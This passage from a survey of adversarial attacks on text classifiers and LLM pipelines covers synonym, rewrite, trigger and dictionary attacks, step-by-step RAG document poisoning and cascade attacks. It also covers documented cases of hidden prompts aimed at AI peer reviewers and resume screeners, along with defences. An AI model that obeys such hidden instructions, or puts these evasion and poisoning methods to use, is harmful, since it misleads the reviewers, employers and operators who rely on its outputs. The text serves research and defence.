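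Pandey and Bhujang measured this with GPT-4o-mini and the same kind of security logs. They counted a summary as misled if it accepted the injected instruction, omitted the attack or reached a harmless conclusion that the log contradicted. Without a defence, the fake end to the log, followed by a fake verdict, misled 96% of summaries. By their count, none of these summaries explicitly labelled the activity benign. The same kind of injection had succeeded on only 17% of entries when the model had to choose a label.

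That count of zero may be too low. The one successful summary they quote calls the entry routine traffic and says it "has been classified as benign", wording that their method for finding explicit labels may have missed. The 96% depends on their broader judgment of what makes a summary misleading, and they tested only one model, on synthetic logs.

Suppose a program summarises each log entry, and a classifier then labels the summary. If the summary leaves out an attack recorded in the entry, the classifier can correctly label the summary as harmless and still be wrong about the entry. Someone would have to compare the summary with the entry to find the error, because the label fits the summary.

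## Attacking many documents when nobody reads them

When a system handles thousands of documents, often nobody makes such a comparison. The operator may look only at totals, such as the share of negative reviews, or let a program act on each label. An attacker can then use clumsy edits but needs many of them. Four things make that practical: a low cost per text, few queries to the target classifier, no human editing, and edits that also work on texts or models the attacker didn't develop them for.

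### What an altered text costs

Sultana and colleagues report that their rewriting attacks on GPT-4o cost an average of $0.015 per text for Static Deceptor and $0.070 for Dynamic Deceptor, or $1,500 and $7,000 for 100,000 texts. On their second spam collection, the attacks succeeded on 44.06% and 47.36% of texts, so an attacker would pay about 3 cents per success with Static Deceptor and 15 cents with Dynamic Deceptor.

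The more expensive attack is poor value on that collection. Over 100,000 messages, it would produce about 3,300 more successes for an extra $5,500, or $1.67 each. On spam text messages, where it doubled the success rate, each extra success would cost about 21 cents.

These figures are for mostly short texts at the API prices of the time. Longer documents would cost more, because nearly every step sends the text to a model again. An attacker who runs Llama-3-70B on their own hardware pays no API fees but needs GPU time. At the rates Sultana and colleagues report, 100,000 texts would take 2,500 GPU-hours with Static Deceptor and 11,700 with Dynamic Deceptor.

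Queries are the main expense in a synonym attack. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) estimated that each successful edit would cost $0.50 to $1 on Google's cloud service, assuming 1,000 queries of 500 characters each. At that price, 100,000 successful edits would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

The attack needs fewer queries because it learns from earlier ones, including the failures. A simple statistical model uses past queries to estimate which words are worth changing, so the attacker does not have to delete every word in turn. When one replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, the attack also gives priority to later replacements that move in a similar direction in the embedding space.

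The method cut TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 404 on whole film reviews, from 827 to 471 on Yelp reviews and from 357 to 188 on news, a saving of 1.8 to 2.8 times. Li and Yang describe the saving as 3 to 30 times, which overstates the method's benefit. The much larger savings came from a genetic attack that had originally used thousands of queries per text.

### One list of edits for many texts

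An attacker can also prepare the edits in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, compiled a dictionary of word substitutions that had changed a classifier's label on film reviews. They chose 200 frequent words, attacked 100 reviews containing each word, and recorded which replacements worked. Each replacement then received a score:

score = C + L + F − S

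C is the drop in the right label's probability, and L is the replacement's importance according to the explanation tool LIME. F is how often the replacement has changed a label, as a share of all substitutions for that word, and S is the loss of similarity to the original text. Each direction has its own dictionary, because a substitution that turns positive labels negative rarely works in reverse. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive review negative, but the reverse change does not reliably turn a negative label positive.

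To attack a new review, the program queries its label, picks the matching dictionary and applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes or it has tried 30 substitutions. It then undoes any it didn't need. After 2,000 practice attacks on the target, a BERT model, the attack succeeded on 99.70% of reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. With a dictionary built on a similar model, and without practice attacks on the target, it succeeded on 97.73% with about 31 queries.

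The second result matters more for a large attack, because the query counts leave out the preparation. Enhos and colleagues describe gathering 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 words, or two million successes in total. Spread over 100,000 reviews, that would add at least 20 queries per review. If an attacker prepares the dictionary on their own model, the target's operator sees none of these queries.

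The comparison with older attacks is less certain. Enhos and colleagues list 107 queries per review for TextFooler, but TextFooler needs one query per word just to rank the words, and Jin and colleagues' film reviews averaged 215 words. Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter texts or a different version of the attack.

Five English teachers labeled 95.6% of the altered texts with their original sentiment, compared with 72% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study of other word-replacement attacks. The dictionary attack changed only about 5% of the words, which may explain the difference. The teachers still described the texts as clunky and rated their similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5.

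### Single words and universal triggers

Some words change the label of many different texts. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured this for every word in BERT's vocabulary. They define κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces one word, at any position where that works. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is then

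ρ = 1 − (average of κ over all words)

They found a ρ of 90.9% on news topics and 83.8% on film-review sentences. An average word could therefore change the label of 9.1% of the news items and 16.2% of the sentences. The strongest 0.1% of words, about 30 in a vocabulary of 30,000, could change as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the sentences. These figures include label changes whether or not the edited text still makes sense.

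Xu and colleagues' attack adds that check. It tries the 50 strongest words at every position, collects up to 50 versions that change the classifier's label, and picks the one that best combines fluency with similarity to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film-review sentences. Human raters said the original label still applied to 87% of the edited news items and 93% of the edited review sentences, so roughly 72% of attacks on news and 87% on reviews fooled the classifier without changing the correct label. In the same ratings, the original label still applied to 69% of the film-review sentences edited by TextFooler and 83% of those edited by CLARE.

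The attacker needs the classifier's gradients to find the strong words efficiently. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute a list of these words and leak it to outsiders. The outsiders would still need to query the classifier, because a 43-word news item offers 2,150 combinations of word and position. They could stop at the first success.

A universal trigger removes the need for even those queries. It is a short phrase that, when added to the front of almost any text, pushes the classifier towards a chosen label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes the original method, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the phrase repeatedly, reducing the classifier's error as measured against the chosen label. A single word was enough to make a sentiment classifier classify negative texts as positive. Longer triggers tended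 to be nonsense because the method updates each word separately.

Triggers can also change what a text means. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports tests on a fact-checking classifier in which the most damaging triggers changed its answer from "supports" to "refutes". These triggers also reversed the meaning of the claim, so the new answer may often have been correct. When the search had to preserve the claim's meaning, the triggers became much weaker. A phrase that works on every text without changing any true label is harder to find than the headline results suggest.

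### Texts that fool a second classifier

An attacker who cannot query the target needs texts that transfer from another model. Sultana and colleagues took the Dynamic Deceptor rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o and tested them on smaller classifiers that were not used in the attack. The last column below is the product of the two rates, which estimates the share of original texts that produced a rewrite that fooled both GPT-4o and the smaller classifier.

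| Texts | Fooled GPT-4o | Of those, fooled the second classifier | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 86.3% | 44% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 99.3% | 47% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 68.5% | 51% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 72.0% | 47% |

Rewrites made with Llama transferred at similar or higher rates, from 82% to 100%. TextFooler's edits transferred far less often, at least on film reviews. This may be because synonym edits exploit patterns specific to one classifier, while a rewrite removes evidence that any classifier would use.

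That explanation is also a reason to distrust the highest rates, because the second classifier may be right about a tweet that no longer contains an insult. The spam results are better evidence, but the second classifier missed about 10% of unaltered spam and was a smaller model than GPT-4o. Transfer from one leading LLM to another could be lower.

### How the attacks compare

The table compares the attacks on the four requirements. Its costs leave out one-off preparation.

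| Attack | Cost per text | Queries per text | Human editing | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | price of the queries | 166 to 1,134 on reviews | none | new search for each text; poor transfer on reviews |
| Substitution dictionary | price of the queries | about 30 | none | same list for all reviews; works on a similar model |
| Strong single words | price of the queries | up to 50 for each word in the text | none | same 50 words for all texts |
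| Universal trigger | almost nothing | none | none | same phrase for all texts |
| Static Deceptor | $0.015 | up to about 9 | none | new rewrite for each text |
| Dynamic Deceptor | $0.070 | up to about 9 | none | new rewrite for each text; many fool other models |
| AddSent | pay for eight workers | up to 5 | yes | new sentence for each question; often fools other models |
| Sentence naming the wanted label | almost nothing | none | none | same sentence for all texts; likely to work on fine-tuned versions |
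| One-relation attack | one or more LLM calls | 0 to 10 | none | new sentence for each text |

Only the original AddSent attack clearly can't scale, because people have to correct every sentence. An LLM could probably make those corrections now. The one-relation attack needs no queries if the attacker accepts a success rate of 26% to 32% on commercial models.

### Moving a total

Suppose a company collects 10,000 reviews, of which 6,000 are negative, and its classifier labels them all correctly. To lower the reported share of negative reviews from 60% to 50%, an attacker has to get 1,000 of them labelled positive. If half the attempts succeed, that takes 2,000 attempts. In general,

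attempts = N × (s − t) / r

where N is the number of documents, s the current share, t the share the attacker wants and r the success rate. At Sultana and colleagues' prices, 2,000 rewrites would cost $30 with Static Deceptor or $140 with Dynamic Deceptor.

A low success rate can make the goal impossible. Morris and colleagues found a success rate of 13.9% on whole film reviews under strict constraints. At that rate, the attacker would need about 7,200 attempts, but there are only 6,000 negative reviews. Altering all of them would lower the share only to 51.7%.

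An attack that is unreliable on a single text has predictable results over thousands. If each of 2,000 attempts independently has a 50% chance of success, between about 956 and 1,044 will succeed in 95% of cases, so the reported share will be within half a percentage point of the goal. An attacker who knows the success rate doesn't need to see any labels. But if the operator has switched to another model, all the attempts may fail.

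The errors must also be in the same direction, because a thousand wrong labels split evenly between positive and negative would leave the total unchanged.

The report shows 50% whether or not the altered reviews keep their meaning. If about 72% of the 1,000 still read as negative, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, 720 labels are wrong and the other 280 are correct labels for texts that the attacker has falsified.

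The hard part is getting access to the negative reviews, since the attacker has to alter one in three of them after they are written and before they are classified. Someone who can only post reviews has the easier option of posting 2,000 positive ones, which also brings the share to 50% (6,000 of 12,000) without an attack on the classifier. Altering texts therefore makes most sense for someone who passes on other people's documents, such as a data supplier, or who wants people to read a negative or abusive message without it being counted as one in the statistics.

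### Planted documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up information before it answers a question. It computes an embedding of the question, finds the documents with the most similar embeddings and puts the top few into the model's prompt. An attacker who adds a document to the collection can influence the answer without changing the question, but only if the search selects that document.

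Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that an ordinary injected instruction never reached the top five results in any of 11 document collections. They therefore put a short string of tokens in front of it, chosen only to make the document match one particular question:

1. Start with an equal chance for every token at each of ten positions.
2. Draw 5,000 strings, put each in front of the instruction, and measure how similar the result's embedding is to the question's.
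3. Keep the best 20% of the strings and raise the chances of the tokens they have in common.
4. Repeat this 30 times and use the best string.

In step 3, a token's new chance at a position is 0.45 times its old chance plus 0.55 times its share among the best strings. If a token started with almost no chance but appears in 10% of the best strings, its chance rises to about 5.5%. The search takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 with one of OpenAI's models and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. The attacker does not need to see the other documents.

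On seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens brought the planted document into the top five almost every time. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but how closely the genuine documents matched the question did. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack worked and as much as 0.82 when it failed. Once the search selected the planted document, most of the 11 open LLMs gave the attacker's fixed answer on nearly all the collections, two of which are for fact-checking.

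However, each document served only one question. Chang and colleagues tested 100 questions per collection and built a new document for each, so covering 100,000 different questions would cost between $21,000 and $76,000. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also allows one planted document per question. One document could still spoil many answers if many people ask the same question, such as 5,000 customers asking how to claim a refund.

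*UniC-RAG* (2025) tries to make one planted text work for a whole group of different questions. The attacker then has to add fewer documents, but each text becomes less effective as its group grows. The attacker must also know what people will ask. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies how much the attacker knows, and notes that knowing two or four words reveals more of a short question than of a long one.

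A classifier that looks up evidence usually bases its search on the document it has to label, which is different each time. One planted text could therefore affect many labels only if the documents are alike, such as thousands of posts repeating the same false claim.

### Attacks on model cascades

Many operators save money with a cascade. A cheap model answers first, and a decision module, often another small model, checks whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, the text goes to a stronger, more expensive model. But if the decision module accepts a wrong answer, the text never reaches the stronger model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026) set out to exploit this weakness in *When Efficiency Backfires*.

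Fooling the weaker model is often not enough, because the decision module may detect that the answer is doubtful and pass the text to the strong model. Sun and colleagues therefore add a suffix in two parts, one aimed at the weaker model and one at the decision module, and optimise them in turn. The attacker can aim to cause wrong answers or unnecessary use of the strong model.

The second aim attacks the operator's budget. If the cheap model and decision module together cost c₁ per text, the strong model costs c₂, and the cascade passes on a share p of the texts, the average cost is

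c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose c₁ is 1 cent, c₂ is 20 cents and p is normally 10%. The average text then costs 3 cents. If an attacker causes every text to be passed on to the strong model, the average rises to 21 cents, more than the 20 cents it would cost to use the strong model alone. The labels might all be correct, in which case nobody checking accuracy would notice the attack.

Sun and colleagues report that, across 33 cascades, their attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised token cost by up to 148.9% and lengthened running time by up to 108.9%. These are maxima, so the effect on a typical cascade would be smaller. The attacker also has the most information when the models and decision rules are public. An outsider who sees only answers, delays and charges must rely on those signals or develop the suffix on substitute models.

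### What a reader would have noticed

A human reader would stop some of these attacks immediately but could not stop others. The table is for a reader who has the document and its label but not the original.

| Edit | What the reader would probably catch | What the reader would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | the wrong label in most cases, and often clumsy wording | which words the attacker changed |
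| Rewrite by an LLM | that a spam message is still spam | that anyone rewrote it |
| Antonym, label stays the same | that the label contradicts the text | that the original meant the opposite |
| Antonym, label changes too | nothing | the falsification |
| Irrelevant sentence | that it has no bearing on the label | – |
| Instruction to the model | the instruction itself | – |
| False claim | an implausible claim | a plausible one |
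| True but misleading remark | often, that it doesn't settle the matter | that an attacker added it |
| Planted document | a wrong answer, if they know the subject | the document, unless they open the sources |

Reading a sample gives limited protection. In the review example, someone who reads 50 of the 10,000 reviews will see about five of the 1,000 that changed label, and three or four of those will still read as negative. A classifier that is normally wrong 5% of the time would produce two or three errors in the sample anyway. To detect the attack, the reader would have to notice that nearly all the errors are negative reviews labeled positive.

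Reused edits are easier to spot across many documents than in one. A single review that calls an actor "brainy" may only seem oddly written, but a pattern is visible when 300 reviews contain the same substitution. An LLM's rewrites vary from text to text, so an attacker who pays a few cents more per text to use one also avoids this pattern.

### What limits the scale

Query limits slow some attacks far more than others. If an operator allows 10,000 queries a day, TextFooler, which uses 827 queries per Yelp review, would take almost 23 years to attack 100,000 reviews. The substitution dictionary would take 300 days and the Deceptor attacks at most about 90, while a universal trigger needs no queries. Using several accounts would shorten these times, but Li and Yang note that so many queries would look suspicious to the operator, like an attempt to overload the service. An attacker who can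 practise on a copy of the model avoids the limit.

Differences between models are harder to overcome. Enhos and colleagues found that the most effective substitutions for the same word differed between BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent one. In Chang and colleagues' tests, documents built with a small Qwen embedding model reached the top five in only 10% of cases when the system used OpenAI's model. Documents built with OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. An attacker who wants to influence many websites at once therefore has to guess which models they use or accept a lower success rate.

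An attacker can alter only the documents whose source they control. A spammer writes every message they send and can alter all of them, but a company that wants its bad reviews to disappear from someone else's statistics can usually alter none of those reviews, however easy the edits become.

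## Cases outside the laboratory

Spammers, companies, researchers and job applicants write documents that software may process before any person reads them, and some have adapted their text to suit the software. These documents are good evidence of what people try, but weaker evidence of whether it works, because outsiders rarely see the classifier's output. Researchers who attack a live service can measure its output, but their tests don't show how often other people do the same.

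### Spam and moderated posts

Biggio and Roli's history describes spammers who misspelled telltale words and added harmless ones to get past filters that summed a weight for each word. Suppose such a filter blocks messages that score above 5, and one message scores 7, with 4 of the points coming from "lottery". Writing "l0ttery" with a zero lowers the score to 3 if the filter doesn't know the new spelling, so the message gets through. Adding three harmless words worth −1 each instead would lower the score to 4, which would also get the message through.

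Senders of email advertisements gain from edits that get their messages past a filter, and they can test these edits by mailing a copy to their own account. A single odd spelling may be a typing error, but if an advertisement misspells only the words a filter looks for, the misspellings are probably deliberate.

The posts in Jian and colleagues' EvoHarmBench show that social media moderation has the same problem. All of them had evaded a platform's moderation, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often a disguise works.

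### Company filings

Public companies in the United States file annual and other reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investment firms use programs to read them. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied whether companies choose their words with these programs in mind. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the final version in 2023.

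The simplest programs that read financial texts count the words that appear on a list of negative words. For years, analysts used a general-purpose list from Harvard. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list made for finance, after finding that almost three-quarters of the negative words on Harvard's list, such as "liability", are not usually negative in that field. Their list became the leading one for these programs, and companies could see exactly which words would be counted against them.

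To estimate how many machine readers a company could expect, Cao and colleagues used records of computers that download filings in large batches. They then fitted the equation

N = β₁ × M × P + β₂ × M + other factors

N is the share of negative words in a filing and M is the expected number of machine downloads. P is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those before 2011; filings from 2011 are excluded. The other factors include ordinary downloads, the year, and the company or its industry. β₂ measures any difference between companies with many and few machine readers before the new list came out, and β₁ measures how much that difference changed afterwards.

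After 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer of the words on the new list. For each standard deviation of extra machine downloads, use fell by a further 9 to 11 words per 10,000, about 5% of the average of roughly 200. Use of words on the older Harvard list did not fall, and in one version of the analysis it rose. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers were replacing words on the new list with synonyms from the Harvard list.

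If so, these companies were carrying out a synonym attack by hand. But the study counts words without comparing what individual sentences mean, so some of the decline could come from companies leaving out bad news altogether. Among the words that are negative only on the new list, "restatement", "declined", "misstatement" and "closure" fell by the largest percentages. The ten most avoided words became 10% to 35% less frequent.

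The recovery from the financial crisis could also explain the result, since companies had less bad news to report. However, the result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for forced departures of chief executives, restatements of accounts and restructurings. Companies with many and few machine readers had also followed similar trends until 2011 and diverged only afterwards. The 2011 date is not a sharp dividing line, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, but the paper had only 10 citations before 2011, compared with 243 by 2013.

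The pattern also fits the companies' incentives. Those about to raise money cut the listed words more, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, told the *Financial Times* that he had been coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

Cao and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, which classifies whole sentences and so should be harder to influence by swapping single words. After Google released BERT in 2018, companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that BERT rated negative in management's discussion of the year's results. This result is weaker evidence than the one for the 2011 list because the data end in 2019, when companies had had little time to adapt to BERT in particular.

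In this case the effect on the classifier is certain, because the study measures the classifier's output. It is less clear whether investors were misled. The proportion of negative words from the new list became a poorer predictor of share prices after 2011, as would be expected if companies were avoiding those words. But predictors of share prices often weaken after publication anyway, because investors start trading on them.

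### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that some research papers posted online contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden in white or microscopic text. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv, one more than the newspaper had. Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint sites and found none.

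Ten of the papers contained instructions for the AI to write a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Including the weaknesses makes the review look more balanced, so an editor is less likely to suspect it.

The count of 18 is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses any other wording, and authors could have hidden an instruction in the version they submitted to a conference and removed it before posting the paper publicly.

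Hidden instructions would benefit a paper's authors if a reviewer gave the paper to a language model and relied on the answer, but nobody has shown that this happened with any of the 18 papers. When Lin tried some hidden instructions himself, they had no effect if the user had explicitly asked for criticism. The effect was much stronger in the laboratory results he cites, where average ratings rose from 5.34 to 7.99.

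One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI where the rules forbid it. Lin rejects this defence because a trap doesn't need to help the author. An author could instead hide an instruction to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer just as well. His argument is convincing about the wording of the instructions but less so about each author's intent, because many of the texts were nearly identical and some authors may have copied them without much thought. Lin therefore calls the practice questionable, a lesser charge than misconduct.

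The rules on AI reviewing were inconsistent at the time. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Since its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI has given every paper an official AI review alongside the human reviews. These AI reviews contain no scores, so a hidden instruction cannot raise a score directly, but it could still soften the criticism that the organisers read.

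### Hidden text in job applications

The best measurement of hidden text in practice comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real resumes from the recruiting platform hireEZ. Their detector first searches for text that a person could not see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. A language model then classifies each hidden passage as an attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting.

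| | Candidate-matching product | Employers' tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Resumes | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged by the detector | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Flagged resumes with instructions | 9.5% | 4.3% |

Most of the hidden text contained no instructions. It usually listed skills, and sometimes experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. By the table's figures, only about 140 resumes, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the machine. News reports have confused the two. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) puts the share with concealed instructions at 1% or more, which is over ten times too high.

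Zhang and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the preference. Screening software often sorts a resume into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. An order to hire the applicant fits none of these fields, so the software may drop it, but a hidden skill goes into the skills field and is scored. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common, probably to satisfy ordinary keyword searches.

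Applicants wrote the hidden text as plain sentences and lists, and none of it resembled the strings of odd tokens that optimised attacks produce. Applicants normally cannot query the employer's software, so they cannot run the searches that most published attacks depend on.

The true share could be slightly below the 1% figure or well above it. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 86% of the detector's flags were right, which would leave about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged resumes. They still call the 1% figure a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some. They found no hidden text in 100 resumes that both this detector and a second one had passed, but a sample of that size cannot rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of such resumes.

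In their data, the practice rose and then fell, although their summary says that it has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the employers' systems, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%, but the estimated number of such resumes still rose because the total number of resumes grew.

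Some flagged text has an innocent origin. The manual check found decorative text in the background colour and fragments of watermarks left by conversion software. iXBT's *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that an applicant may have used a template that already contained hidden text. Even text that an applicant hid deliberately may be true. If it lists a skill the applicant has, software that counts the skill makes no mistake about the applicant. If the skill is invented, the applicant has falsified the document, as they could have done in visible text, where an interviewer would be more likely to ask about it.

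It is unknown whether any of this got someone an interview. The resume data did not include hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not test the hidden text on working systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which added self-promotion improved a resume's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them added it. The advantage collapsed when many did, presumably because the added claims no longer distinguished one candidate from another.

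Individual cases from employers give more detail but little evidence of whether hidden instructions work. According to People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, the head of the captioning company InnoCaption found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job, with instructions for AI systems to rate the applicant as highly qualified. Black Enterprise reports that a scientist hiring a laboratory technician posted in July 2026 that she had found instructions in white 2.25-point type. It is hard to see an innocent reason for either text. Such cases become public only when someone notices the text, so any that worked are probably missing from these reports.

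### Researchers' tests of live services

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. In February 2017, shortly after its launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues attacked it through its public demonstration page (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They took nine toxic phrases from the page's examples and altered the offensive words by adding a dot or spaces, doubling a letter or swapping two letters. Separately, they added "not" to the original phrases. The table gives two of the phrases and the averages for all nine.

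| Phrase | Original score | Misspelled | With "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| Average of nine phrases | 85% | 14% | 76% |

The misspellings are meaning-preserving attacks, since readers can still recognise the insult. Most of the negations are meaning-changing attacks, because a comment that says someone is not stupid should no longer count as toxic. Perspective failed on both, probably because its scores depended heavily on particular words.

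Finding a misspelling that worked took trial and error, because the service was fairly robust to random ones. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a reusable list. The practical harm would have depended on how a website used the scores. *The New York Times* planned to have Perspective flag comments for its human moderators, so they might never have seen a disguised insult. The nine phrases tested were hand-picked, so they show that the weakness exists but don't give a reliable success rate.

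*TextBugger* (2018) extended such attacks to commercial sentiment and toxicity classifiers from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Several of them misclassified its edited texts, including some that had been developed on the researchers' own models. In a user study, the edits had little effect on people's understanding of the texts. These results apply to the services as they were in 2018, and the companies may have replaced the models since then.

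Perspective's developers updated the model in 2022. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found what they call troubling shortcomings in several categories of toxic language, though they used a new set of tests.

In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) tested negation again. They took 800 comments from Jigsaw's test data and put "not" before the words that contributed most to the toxicity score. Perspective rated only 0.3% of the altered comments, about two or three, as non-toxic.

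That figure makes Perspective look worse than it was. Alexiou and Mertoguno counted every altered comment as non-toxic, but many contained other abuse that the edit left in place. One comment was a crude insult addressed to the reader, and it would still have been rude with "not" added before the rude words. A high score was therefore often correct. The result for Hosseini and colleagues' first phrase is easier to interpret. The altered phrase said that people who disagree about climate change are "not" idiots, and it scored 80%, compared with 73% in 2017.

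The date of these tests is also uncertain. The paper appeared in February 2026 but cites web pages last accessed in April 2022, so the tests may be several years older than the paper. The tests did not include misspellings, so they do not show whether the simplest trick from 2017, putting a dot in the middle of an insult, still worked.

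## Defences and what they guarantee

A defence can make attacks fail more often, prove that certain edits will fail, flag suspicious texts or use information from outside the text. The table compares the main options.

| Defence | What it promises | Edits it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | fewer successful attacks, with no guarantee | edits like those in training | extra training, and sometimes new weaknesses |
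| Certified robustness | no covered edit can change the label | substitutions on a fixed list of synonyms | lower accuracy, or thousands of classifier calls per text |
| Detection | a warning about most attacked texts | replaced words that look out of place | false alarms |
| Sanitiser | removal of known tricks | patterns its author listed | little, but attackers can reword |
| Proof of origin | evidence of who sent a document and that nobody has changed it since | edits by anyone except the sender | senders must take part |
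| Second source | independent support for a claim | false but plausible claims | delay, and some claims have no second source |
| Sampled human review | an estimate of how many labels are wrong | edits a reader would notice | staff time |

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier's own training texts and trains it on the edited versions, keeping the original labels. Ideally, training would minimise the sum, over all training texts x, of

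max L(f(x′), O(x)) over all x′ in S(x)

where S(x) is the set of permitted edits of x and L measures the classifier's error. Finding the worst edit of every text would take far too long, so developers use whatever edits an attack happens to find. A better search may still find one that works. Training against one kind of edit can also make another more effective, as Chen and colleagues found with synonyms and antonyms.

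In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues tested how far the protection extends on three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers so developers can train it to give better ones. None of these models assigns labels, but the rerankers and reward models resemble a fine-tuned classifier because each is a pretrained language model with one new layer on top.

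During training, the researchers made a small edit x′ to each text x and added a penalty if the edit raised the model's score s:

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The weight of the penalty is w. Some models were trained on scrambled letters and words, some on token swaps chosen with HotFlip's gradients, and some on inserted text. Others were trained on a combination of these edits and small changes to the embeddings.

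The table gives attack success rates for the rerankers. For scrambling and word swaps, the attacker edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. The average number of edits is in brackets, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits. For unrelated sentences, an attack succeeded if adding one to a highly relevant passage raised the passage's score.

| Trained on | Scrambling | Word swaps from a masked language model | Unrelated sentence |
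|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 94.2% (122) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Scrambling | 75.6% (270) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| Combination | 80.8% (273) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

Training on scrambling or swaps did not protect the reranker against added sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with the other edits. In reward models, some protection did carry over between attack types, as training on inserted text raised the average number of scrambling edits an attacker needed from 98 to 163.

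The high success rates in the first two columns partly reflect a very long search, so the number of edits is a better measure of progress. The combination more than doubled the number of edits a scrambling attack needed, but increased the number a word-swap attack needed by only a third. It hardly hurt the models' ordinary performance, raising the rerankers' average score on search tests from 61.5 to 62.4 and lowering the reward models' accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%.

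### Why checking every variant fails

Suppose a text has ten words and each has five synonyms. Counting the original, there are six choices for each word and 6^10 = 60,466,176 versions of the text. A classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second would need almost 17 hours to check them all. For a 215-word film review with five synonyms per word, the number of versions has 168 digits.

Certified robustness replaces this search with a proof. A classifier is certified on a text if the proof shows that no combination of substitutions from the list can make it predict a wrong label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the proof succeeds.

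Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues separately published the first certified defences against word substitution in 2019. Both used interval bounds. For each number in a word's embedding, they find the lowest and highest values among the word and its synonyms. They then pass these ranges through the network, layer by layer, in place of single numbers. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no combination of synonyms can change the answer.

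The ranges tend to grow wider than necessary. Suppose a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. One layer computes a + b, which lies between 0 and 2, and a − b, which lies between −1 and 1. If the next layer adds these results, the method gives a range of −1 to 3, but the true sum is always 2a, which lies between 0 and 2. The method doesn't account for a + b and a − b depending on the same two values, so it may fail to certify a text that no listed substitution could affect.

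### Voting over random substitutions

A different proof treats the classifier as a sealed box. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, let random versions of a text vote on its label:

1. List the synonyms an attacker may use for each word. Ye and colleagues took words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in counter-fitted embeddings.
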